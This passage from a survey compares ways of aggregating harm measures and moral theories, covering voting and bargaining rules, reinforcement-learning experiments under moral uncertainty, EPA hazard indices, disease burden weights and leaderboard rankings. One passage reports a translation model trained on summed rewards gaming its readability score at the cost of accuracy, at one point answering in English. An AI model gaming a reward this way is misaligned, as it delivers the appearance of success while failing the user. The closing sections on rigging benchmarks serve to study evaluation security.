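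Measurement errors change Borda scores in jumps. Against the original list, X's score is the same whether it has 1.1 violations per thousand sessions or 7.9, because no reference system lies between those values. But if its measured rate falls from 1.01 to 0.99, it overtakes Q, gains two points and passes. Distinguishing those two rates would require a very large number of test sessions. A regulator can apply the rule to the upper end of each error interval, which is sound, but the candidate may then lose as many points from a tiny interval that contains a reference system's score as from a wide one.

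Under bargaining, errors matter most near the disagreement point. With a limit of 10 violations, a system measured at 9.5, give or take 0.4, has a gain of between 0.1 and 0.9. With equal credences, its product could vary by a factor of nine. The same error on a system with 2 violations changes the product by only about 5% in either direction. (These comparisons are derived.)

### Computing the harm scores themselves

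All these methods assume that someone has already calculated hᵢ(q, a), the harm of each action in each state. That can be difficult for the causal definitions of harm.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether an action harmed someone, when all background factors are known, belongs to the complexity class DP. Solving a problem in this class means checking that one thing exists, such as a better outcome under a different action, and that another does not. Deciding harm is at least as hard as deciding causation on their definition.

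To compute the amount of harm, their algorithm lists the possible values in order and repeatedly tests whether the harm is at least the middle remaining value. With 1,000 possible values, this takes about ten tests, each of which is an NP problem. They prove that the task is complete for the class of functions computable in polynomial time with logarithmically many such tests. Computing harm would therefore be fast if NP problems could be solved fast, but no polynomial-time method is currently known.

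The measure of Richens and colleagues is simpler when the background factors are known, because it requires only two evaluations of the model's equations. Real assessments have to average over unknown background factors under either definition, which can take a lot of computation when there are many.

A regulator can do this work before verification and store the results in a table. The harm measure then enters the linear program like any other, however complicated its definition. The table has to assign a fixed expected harm to each action in each state, so if the harm depends on earlier events, the modeller must include those events in the state. This can make the model much larger, and the running times are polynomial in the size of this larger model.

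## Experiments with simulated agents

A proof can cover every policy that a model allows, but it does not show which policy an agent will learn. To find out, several groups have built agents that act on a combining rule in a simulated world. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) ran the first experiments with simulated agents and rival moral theories in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Their agents move around small grids modelled on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X is between 1 and 10, and the agent can divert it by reaching a switch in time. Some versions add other options. The table gives the choiceworthiness of each outcome.

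| Version | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley into 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push a large man into its path | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Divert the trolley into 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley into 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Trigger a mass disaster | −300 | −10 |

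### Nash voting and variance voting

In Nash voting, each theory has its own voter, a small neural network that starts every run with the same budget. At each step, the voter casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each action, and the size of each vote is subtracted from its budget. The program multiplies each vote by the credence of the voter's theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The voters train against each other, each to get the best result for its own theory. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing only its own votes.

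Nash bargaining and Nash voting are different procedures, though both are named after John Nash. Nash bargaining multiplies the theories' gains, which favours compromise. In the double trolley problem with ten people on the track, the two theories' gains over their worst scores are 9 and 0 for pushing, 8 and 3 for diverting, and 0 and 4 for doing nothing. Only diverting gives both theories a gain, so bargaining selects it whenever both have some credence (a derived result). Nash voting doesn't inherently favour compromise, because each voter is trying to win.

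Ecoffet and Lehman scaled each theory's votes by credence, rather than its budget, because scaling budgets can give a theory more voting power when it is split into several versions. Suppose a vote is the square root of the budget spent on it, and each theory's budget equals its credence. Deontology, with 40% credence, would cast a vote of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and lose to utilitarianism's √0.6 ≈ 0.77. If the designer then split deontology into two versions with 20% each, their combined vote would be 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89, and they would win.

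Variance voting leaves no room for strategy, because the program calculates each theory's votes from its actual preferences. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total choiceworthiness that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the combined policy. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ wᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where wᵢ is the credence and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the actions in that state. The program calculates the variance of Qᵢ among the actions in each state, averages it over the states the agent encounters, and takes the square root to get σᵢ. Averaging over states keeps credence alone from deciding every two-option choice.

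### Stakes, compromise and doomsday

In the classic trolley problem, each voter under Nash voting used its whole budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won whether two people or ten were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the voters sometimes saved their budgets for it, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

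Variance voting responded to the stakes even in a single problem. A simplified version with one decision per run and X spread evenly from 1 to 10 shows how. The standard deviations are 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so at equal credence the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. (The figures for simplified versions here and below are derived.)

In the double problem, the obvious compromise is to divert the trolley into two people. Nash voting never chose it, apart from small artefacts. A theory with slightly more credence could decide the outcome entirely. The voters did sometimes reach the compromise after training against opponents whose theory they did not know in advance, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. In the simplified version with ten people on the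 track, it does so when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.14 and 0.80.

The doomsday version reveals a weakness of variance voting. Both theories rate the disaster as by far the worst outcome, and the agent never triggers it, but adding it as an option made variance voting switch from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases. The disaster increases the spread of utilitarian scores far more than that of deontological scores, so each life on the track counts for less. In the simplified version, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Nash voting was unaffected.

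Ignoring dominated options, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose, would solve this case. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the option would no longer be excluded if the agent gave even a tiny credence to a third theory that favoured disaster. They reject lotteries between theories for a similar reason. If an agent draws a theory at random at every step, weighted by credence, and a theory with 0.1% credence favours disaster, the chance of a disaster within a thousand steps is about 63% (a derived figure).

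One counterexample is enough to prove that a rule has a flaw, even in a grid this small. But the grid can't establish how often the flaw matters or even which way it shifts verdicts, because both depend on numbers the experimenters chose. For example, if deontology also scored the disaster at −300, adding that theory would make the agent more willing to divert the trolley. At equal credence, the agent would divert it for about two people instead of six.

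### Unstable training

Some of the results are less certain than the neat pattern suggests. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, for ten million steps, and saved a map of its decisions every 500,000 steps. Nash voting often failed to converge, and when it did, they published the map that seemed closest to the equilibrium. When the agent faced two double trolley problems in a row, Nash voting was so unstable that they could not tell whether an equilibrium existed. Charging voters the square of each vote, which economists usually recommend, made training less stable.

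Variance voting was unstable in only one experiment, where it oscillated around an equilibrium. But Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which their algorithm can never settle. The agent has equal credence in two theories and chooses between two branches. Taking one branch gives the theories variances of 1,252 and 1,300, which makes the other branch win the vote. Taking that branch swaps the variances, so the agent keeps switching. Recomputed scaling generally carries this risk because the agent's behaviour changes the scale used to evaluate it, whereas fixed scaling would prevent the cycle.

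Another experiment shows why forecasts have to assume that the agent will follow the combined policy. To push the large man, the agent must first lie to a guard. The lie doesn't matter under utilitarianism and is mildly wrong under deontology. When the program scored the lie as if the next step would be chosen on utilitarian grounds alone, the agent often lied and then did not push. Compared with doing nothing, that outcome is worse under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. The variance voting formula avoids this mistake because Qᵢ is calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow the combined policy afterwards.

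### Monitoring five warehouses

The experiments of Alamdari and colleagues involve more parties and a larger world. An inspector monitors five warehouses, each of which is normal, at risk or having an incident, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. The inspector can visit one warehouse per step, which returns it to normal. Each of the others gets worse with a probability between 50% and 80%. Agents lose reward when an incident occurs in a warehouse they care about, and every visit carries a small penalty.

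In one scenario, each of five agents cares about a different warehouse. In the other, each of ten agents cares about a random selection. The size of each agent's penalties is also random and can differ between agents by a factor of up to 20 in the first scenario and 40 in the second.

Alamdari and colleagues compared six rules. The utilitarian rule maximizes total reward, and the egalitarian rule maximizes the lowest reward, then the next lowest. The other four use only each agent's ranking of policies. Two of them maximize the number of agents who rank the chosen policy above 80% and 90% of all policies, respectively. The others are the volumetric Borda rule and max-quantile, which maximizes the lowest rank any agent gives the policy.

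The table shows averages over ten random instances. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' rewards, so higher is better. Both use rewards rescaled so that each agent's worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini index, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
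| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian rule achieved the highest total by almost ignoring one agent. Even the egalitarian rule produced unequal results, because the agent with the lowest raw reward may simply be the one with the largest penalties. Multiplying an agent's rewards by ten can change the policy under either rule, but not under the four ranking rules.

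This is good evidence against adding raw scores, but it does not favour ranks over range normalization. The experimenters rescaled the rewards to measure fairness but not before applying the utilitarian rule, so they never tested a sum of normalized rewards. Their fairness measures also rest on the range rule's main assumption, that an equal share of each agent's range is an equal benefit.

Alamdari and colleagues estimated the ranks by sampling 500,000 random policies and fitting a curve to each agent's results. These estimates are accurate enough to compare rules, but a verifier would also need a proven bound on the error.

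### Choosing by hypothetical regret

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested judging a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a procedure for machines that can apply several moral theories at once. In one example, taken from Hansson, you can have an apple or toss a coin to win a holiday in Hawaii. If you take the apple, you can regret missing a good chance of something much better, but if you toss the coin and lose, you have nothing to regret, because the toss was the better bet when you made it.

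Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the procedure from single decisions to sequences of actions. The planner first discards policies that another policy dominates. It then considers every course of events h that could follow from each remaining policy π. Another policy's course of events "attacks" h on a given theory if it turned out better on that theory and the other policy also had the better expected result on it. The planner picks the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is

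N(π) = Σ P(h) · (number of attacks on h)

where P(h) is the probability of h under π. Taking the apple scores 1 and tossing the coin scores 0.

The planner compares outcomes only within each theory, so it needs no common scale. It also doesn't use credences. Users can rank one theory strictly above another, and the lower theory's attacks then can't defeat a policy that the higher theory favours. Theories without such a ranking count equally.

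The test case is a dilemma from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some. A new supply will arrive in 200 minutes. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. Hal can wait, or he can go to Carla's house and steal her insulin, with a 20% risk of arrest.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
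|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Both, plus an absolute ban on stealing, all ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |

A non-acceptability above zero indicates a dilemma, since some possible outcome would leave grounds for regret. In another run, the ban on stealing had an exception for theft with compensation. Hal then stole the insulin and left the larger of two possible payments, which gave a non-acceptability of 0.147. But Carla's welfare also ranked below Hal's in that run, so the lower figure is not due to the milder rule alone.

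The planner avoids a common scale by counting every regret equally, so a regret about a theft adds as much as an equally likely regret about a death. When every policy has one certain outcome and there are no ties, N(π) is the number of better policies, added up over the theories. Minimizing it is then equivalent to maximizing the Borda score with equal credences (a derived result). Against the six invented systems, X has four attacks and T has three, so X fails, as it did under the Borda rule. Like that rule, the procedure therefore depends on which alternatives are on the list.

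The method can also require a lot of computation, because the number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially. The planner took less than a tenth of a second on the insulin model, but that model has only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

### Weighing principles in a self-driving car

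Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, took the more familiar approach of a weighted sum. Their software generates many possible paths for the car and estimates each road user's risk on each path, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a model of serious injuries based on American crash data. The cost of a path's risks is

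J = w_B · (J_B − J_R) + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M

The terms represent four principles:

- J_B is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E is the average difference between two road users' risks.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The car takes a path above this limit only if no path within it is available. The limit resembles a union check, except that the planner must always choose a path, whereas a regulator can refuse every candidate.

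Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. They compared the planner with a selfish planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

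Among the 100 highest risks for each group, pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk under the ethical planner than under the selfish planner, while the car's own risk rose by a smaller amount. In the accidents that actually occurred, however, total harm to road users outside the car was about the same under both planners. The experimenters attribute the difference between risks and actual harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

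The simulations used only one set of weights, so they do not show how outcomes change with the weights. A small worked example shows that the weights can change which path the car takes. Suppose one path gives two people a risk of 2% each, while another gives one person 3% and the other none. The average risk is 2% on the first path and 1.5% on the second, and the gap between the two people's risks is zero on the first and 3 percentage points on the second. If average risk and equality have equal weight, the car takes the first path. It takes the second if equality has less than a sixth of the weight of average risk.

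Even with equal weights, the terms can differ in influence, because J_M ignores probability and so can be many times larger than the others. Geisslinger and colleagues shrink it by raising it to an adjustable power, which amounts to setting by hand how it trades off against the other terms. They say the weights should come from a social consensus and may differ between countries.

### Normalizing rewards for language models

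Developers of language models face the same problem of units when they train a model on several rewards. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If developers sum the rewards before making this comparison, the reward with the largest variance largely determines which answers are reinforced.

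In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) instead divide each reward by its standard deviation within the group and add the results. This is variance normalization with equal credences. They prove that, in large groups, each of K uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of 1/√K with the total, whatever its original scale.

They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and one for readability. Another language model then compared the translations with those of the untrained model. These are the results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model:

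| Training method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Rewards added first (GRPO) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Each reward normalized first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

With the plain sum, the model learned to raise its readability score in ways that made it less accurate. In one example, it answered in simple English instead of Japanese. Normalizing each reward before summing also gave the best overall ratings with two other models, and in translation into Chinese.

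According to *SAW* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that adding rewards before normalizing them can also make distinct combinations of rewards indistinguishable, since an answer that earns only the first of two equal rewards has the same total as one that earns only the second. They too recommend normalizing each reward separately.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that when rewards are noisy and close together, the division turns tiny differences into large ones, and that removing it improved training. Removing it made little difference for mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. A regulator would probably face the same problem with a harm measure on which the reference systems barely differ, because measurement error could account for most of the spread.

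This kind of training normalizes each answer's score against the group of answers sampled for the same prompt, so the reference set changes with every prompt. That is acceptable for ranking answers within a group, but a normalized score could not serve as a fixed safety limit.

No published experiment appears to compare range normalization, variance normalization, Borda scores and bargaining on the same language model. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) is related, but it pools several models' judgements under each moral theory and does not combine the theories.

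### Whether rewards can represent morality

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question the use of rewards themselves. A single moral reward lets an action be good or bad in only one respect, whereas people usually have several reasons for and against an action. Training on a vector of rewards, one for each value, is better on this point. But in the main example they discuss, the designers rank the values in a fixed order, and the agent always satisfies a higher value before considering a lower one.

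They object that the importance of moral considerations varies with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. A fixed order cannot represent this. The objection is weaker against a weighted aggregate, in which a serious breach of a promise can outweigh a small loss of welfare and a death can outweigh a missed dinner. But the exchange rate between harms is the same in every situation, so a regulator who thinks a privacy violation is worse in a hospital than in a game would have to build that difference into the harm measure.

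Knoks and Slavkovik also criticize an experiment in which a Pac-Man agent learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The rewards it learned mixed this prohibition with the ordinary aims of the game, so they provided no separate standard for calling its behaviour moral. This is a reason for a safety check to keep each harm measure's score after combining them.

Simplified cases are also an unreliable source of credences. Szabo and Modgil describe a self-driving car in a narrow tunnel that can either hit three pedestrians or crash into the wall, probably killing its passenger. People might say it should crash. But if the real tunnel is wider, the car could instead scrape along the wall, putting the passenger at some risk and seriously injuring one pedestrian. The sacrifice then no longer seems obligatory, even if crashing would still cause the least harm overall. Credences based on answers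 to the two-option case would give too much weight to the theory that demands the sacrifice.

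## Harm indices and leaderboards already in use

Public bodies have combined different kinds of harm into single numbers for decades, and each had to work out how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. Most divide each harm by a reference amount, taken from toxicology, pollution statistics or public surveys, and add the results. Range and variance normalization also divide by a reference amount, but they take it from the spread of the scores.

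### Dividing by a tolerable limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a hazard index for mixtures of chemicals. Let Eᵢ be a person's exposure to chemical i, and let Lᵢ be its reference level, the highest exposure at which the agency expects no harm. The index is

HI = Σ Eᵢ / Lᵢ

According to FRTR, a roundtable of US agencies that clean up polluted land, an index above 1 indicates a potential risk at sites in Superfund, the federal clean-up programme. Assessors there treat cancer separately. Cancer risks are all probabilities, so assessors add them directly and compare the total with a target between one in a million and one in ten thousand.

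In 2024 EPA put the index into a drinking-water rule for PFAS, a family of durable industrial chemicals often called "forever chemicals". EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Hazard Index* (2024) gives the formula for four of them, with concentrations in parts per trillion:

HI = HFPO-DA/10 + PFBS/2,000 + PFNA/10 + PFHxS/10

Water violates the standard if the index, a weighted sum, exceeds 1. The final rule (EPA, 2024) also limits PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA to 10 parts per trillion each. The rule therefore combines the weighted sum with a union check, under which exceeding any one limit is a violation. The sum is stricter. Water with 6 parts per trillion of each of these three chemicals meets every separate limit, but its index is 1.8 (a derived example).

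In an example from EPA (2024), the index changes how often a water supplier must test. Suppliers that stay below a set of trigger levels, half the limits for these chemicals, may qualify to test only once every three years. The sample in the example contains 2.8 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 2.1 of PFNA, both well below their triggers of 5. But the index is 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49, which rounds to 0.5 and reaches the index's own trigger, so the supplier must test every quarter. Both readings are also below the agency's "practical quantitation levels" of 3.0 and 4.0, the lowest concentrations that laboratories can routinely measure with confidence, so the result depends on rounding and on two uncertain measurements.

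The formula treats 200 units of PFBS as equivalent to one unit of PFHxS, a ratio based on evidence about each chemical's effects. If the formula used range or variance normalization instead, the ratio would depend on how contaminated other towns' water was.

A regulator could scale harm measures in the same way. Suppose she decides that a welfare loss of 50 and a rate of 5 violations per thousand sessions are each just tolerable. The tolerated system T then scores 23/50 + 0/5 = 0.46, and the candidate X scores 16/50 + 2/5 = 0.72. Both are below 1 and pass. The limits supply the scale and the threshold together, so she does not need a tolerated system at all. (The figures are derived from invented limits.)

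The method assumes that reaching one limit is as bad as reaching another. Even for chemicals this is only roughly true, because toxicologists build larger safety margins into the reference levels of substances they know less about. Poorly studied chemicals therefore tend to count for more. Adding the ratios also assumes that the effects accumulate. EPA had evidence of this for its four chemicals, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a welfare loss and a rights violation to accumulate.

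A harm with no tolerable level does not fit the formula, because the formula would require dividing by zero. The same drinking-water rule covers two such cases, PFOA and PFOS, for which the agency's health goal is zero. It regulates them outside the index, with separate limits of 4 parts per trillion that take feasibility into account. A regulator who gives some credence to an absolutist theory of rights would have to do something similar.

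#### The rule's legal status

The dispute over the PFAS rule is about procedure. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) proposes to repeal the index and the three separate limits that accompany it. The agency now argues that it acted unlawfully in 2023 when it proposed these standards alongside its preliminary decision to regulate the chemicals, because the statute requires a final decision first. The environmental group NRDC (2026) replied that this reading is wrong.

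EPA had already asked a federal appeals court to strike down the four standards. The court refused in January 2026, finding the merits "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (Bloomberg Law, *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits*, 2026). It heard oral arguments on September 18, 2026 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*). The repeal was still not final on November 21, so the 2024 requirements remained in place (Jones, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, 2026).

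### Dividing by existing pollution

Life-cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Analysts first express each kind of effect in a single unit, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for climate change. If they want one score, they then calculate

S = Σ wᵢ · Iᵢ / Nᵢ

where Iᵢ is the product's effect in category i, Nᵢ is a reference amount and wᵢ is a weight. The reference is usually the total effect of a region or the whole world in one year, often divided by its population.

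The choice of region can change which product ranks first. In the made-up example below, both categories have equal weight and lower totals are better. The average person in either region causes 8,000 kg of carbon dioxide emissions a year, but releases 2 kg of phosphorus into water in the cleaner region and 10 kg in the dirtier one.

| Product | Carbon dioxide | Phosphorus | Total × 1,000, cleaner region | Total × 1,000, dirtier region |
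|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 kg | 2 g | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| B | 8 kg | 4 g | 3.00 | 1.40 |

B releases twice as much phosphorus as A, and it ranks ahead of A only where the water is already in worse condition. Dividing by existing pollution makes each additional gram seem smaller. A regulator who divided rights violations by the industry total would have the same problem, because each violation would count for less as violations became more common.

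The Swiss "ecological scarcity" method weights each gram of a substance by F/Fₖ², where F is the country's current emissions and Fₖ is the tolerable level its environmental policy aims for. This weight is 1/F multiplied by (F/Fₖ)². Doubling current emissions therefore doubles the weight of each gram, whereas 1/F alone would halve it.

ISO 14044, the international standard for life-cycle assessment, forbids weighting in studies that support public claims that one product is better than a competitor's. The stated reason is that weights reflect value choices, which differ between people and organisations. Companies must instead compare the products category by category, which leaves pairs such as A and B unranked, as a union check does.

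The European Commission's Environmental Footprint method, by contrast, requires weights. It combines 16 categories and gives climate change the largest share, about 21%. The weights draw on surveys of the public and of experts, with a reduction for categories whose data are less reliable. Uncertainty therefore makes a harm count for less, whereas the safety margins in the hazard index make it count for more. The European adjustment suits product comparisons because it keeps noisy data from deciding the result. A safety check needs the opposite adjustment, since otherwise a system could look safer because one of its harms had been poorly measured.

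### Asking the public for an exchange rate

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, measured in disability-adjusted life years. This measure adds the years lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, with each year in poor health multiplied by a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). A year lived with a condition weighted 0.2 therefore counts as a fifth of a year lost to death.

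In the study's 1990s version, panels of health professionals set the weights. For the 2010 version, researchers surveyed about 30,000 people in several countries and online. For each question, respondents read about two people with different health problems and said which was healthier. A statistical model turned the answers into a numerical scale, placing two conditions far apart when respondents nearly all agreed and close together when they were evenly divided.

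That scale still had no fixed link to death, so some respondents also compared health programmes, such as one that prevents 1,000 deaths and one that prevents a larger number of cases of a non-fatal illness. Someone who judges preventing 5,000 cases equivalent to preventing 1,000 deaths in effect gives the illness a weight of 0.2.

The new method greatly changed some results. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2, so the same number of blind people accounted for only a third as much lost health. Critics objected that asking who is "healthier" leaves out much of what makes blindness a burden. Wording also mattered. In the next version, for 2013, the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.03 to more than 0.2 after the researchers added difficulty communicating to its description.

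A regulator could run similar surveys by describing pairs of incidents and asking which is worse. The answers would give her an exchange rate that reflects how serious people think the harms are. She would have to write the descriptions carefully, and the method would conflict with some of the theories behind her harm measures. For example, a defender of rights may hold that the wrongness of a violation does not depend on majority opinion.

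SafetyAnalyst, a 2024 system for screening requests to language models, combines the possible harms and benefits of answering a request into one harmfulness score. A language model lists the effects an answer could have on different people and rates each for likelihood, severity and immediacy. A weighted formula then combines these ratings into the score. The developers chose the weights that best reproduced existing labels of whole requests as harmful or harmless, though users can change them to suit their own priorities. Anyone can inspect the weights and check the arithmetic, but the score can still be wrong if the model's list of effects or the labels used to set the weights are wrong.

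### Re-ranking AI leaderboards

Most AI leaderboards rank systems by capability instead of harm, but they also have to combine scores on different scales. Their designers usually take a simple average across tasks. Since the data are public, researchers have recalculated the rankings under other rules.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, compared rankings by average score with rankings by Borda count on three language benchmarks. Both methods ranked the same system first on each benchmark, and their full rankings were similar. But on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the system with the third-best average came sixth under Borda. The rankings differed much more when the researchers used scores on individual test items. They compared the average, a Borda count over all items, and a Borda count within each task followed by another across tasks. On eight of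 nine datasets, the three methods produced three different winners.

They also ran simulations with 20 systems and 20 tasks in which the correct ranking was known. Multiplying one task's scores by a number between 2 and 7, depending on how clearly the systems differed, was enough to make the ranking by average score almost completely wrong, but it did not change the Borda rankings.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to GLUE, a set of English-language tasks whose leaderboard includes the scores of human test-takers. The Borda rule kept the same top four as the average, but two other rules moved humans up 13 places to second. One of these counts only first places, and the other gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Humans rose because they were the best on a few tasks and both rules give little weight to how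 low a competitor ranks on the others. Neither rule would therefore suit a safety check, since a system could pass by being the least harmful on one measure while being terrible on another.

The weights on tasks also affect which system wins. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of 22 systems could win or tie every head-to-head comparison under some choice of weights. No system beat all the others with equal weights, but T5 does if two of the tasks share all the weight. Linear programming finds such weights quickly, so a developer with a say in the weights could easily work out which to ask for.

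The same study started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked. Borda rankings changed about 8 times per run on GLUE, which had 30 systems, and about 5 times on SuperGLUE. Rankings by average score never changed, because each system's average depends only on its own results.

### When majority comparisons are consistent

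Under average rank, which is equivalent to Borda, adding one model can reverse the order of two others. Pairwise majority rankings avoid this problem but can contain cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in the results of 22 language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters. In 51 subjects, some set of measures and models produced a cycle in the majority preferences. In 44, adding one model reversed the order of two others under average rank.

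These counts show that the problems can occur in most subjects, but not how often they arise in a typical comparison. When the researchers tested many groups of three to five models with various sets of measures, majority preferences had no cycles 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

Arrow's theorem assumes that the measures may rank the systems in any way whatever. *Beyond Arrow* identifies three patterns under which majority comparisons satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions:

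- Single-peaked rankings: the models can stand in a line such that every measure ranks them lower the further they are, in either direction, from its top choice.
- Group-separable rankings: every set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each measure places one group entirely above the other.
- Nearly identical rankings: any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns also require an odd number of measures. On questions about human ageing, for example, a newer version of GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, an older version ranks first on length, and GPT-3.5 ranks first on speed. These rankings are single-peaked if the models are ordered with the older GPT-4 in the middle. The older GPT-4 then beats each of the others on two of the three measures.

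A list of AI systems that differed mainly in how readily they refuse requests might have this structure, with each harm measure favouring a different refusal rate. The measures can be weighted by credence instead of having equal votes, provided that no group of measures has exactly half the total credence (a derived extension). Like Tarsney's uncovered set, the approach can produce a compromise only if there are at least three measures and none has more than half the credence.

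The patterns are less common when the measures capture different things, which is when a regulator would most need them. With three measures of accuracy, which all capture much the same thing, nearly every set of rankings was single-peaked. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 40% were single-peaked, although 81% had no cycles. Rival definitions of harm are probably more like the second case. Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing for cycles directly if none of the patterns holds. If there is a cycle, the evaluator can look for one model that beats all the others, or report a shortlist. Among 80 datasets from OpenML, another collection of benchmarks, only 4 fitted one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had a clear winner.

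### How hard it is to cheat on the test

Moral theories cannot vote tactically, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, but developers can change the scores that their systems get.

The most direct way to rig a leaderboard is to train a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in training to reach first place. It assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else. The table shows the median result across all models on each leaderboard. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. It ranks models in the same order as Borda scores when there are no ties.

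| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A developer can easily manipulate an average by picking the tasks where the model can gain most, because a large gain on one task makes up for small deficits on many others. Under mean win rate, a perfect score on a task counts no more than narrowly coming first, so the model has to win on almost every task.

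The medians describe a typical model, but developers are most tempted to game a ranking when their models are already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer if the ranking used the average, compared with 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. Mean win rate, a Borda-style rule, was therefore less secure than pairwise majority for these models.

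Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda rule. This gives little practical protection, since they solved the problem exactly for thousands of models with standard software. In a safety check with six harm measures, a developer could try all 64 possible sets of measures to target.

### Choosing the comparison systems

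The rigging study holds the set of rival models fixed, so it doesn't cover the manipulation to which the Borda rule is most exposed, adding a new rival. *Beyond Arrow* gives an example from one subject of MMLU, where Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down the speed ranking. Someone could add a model deliberately to get the same effect.

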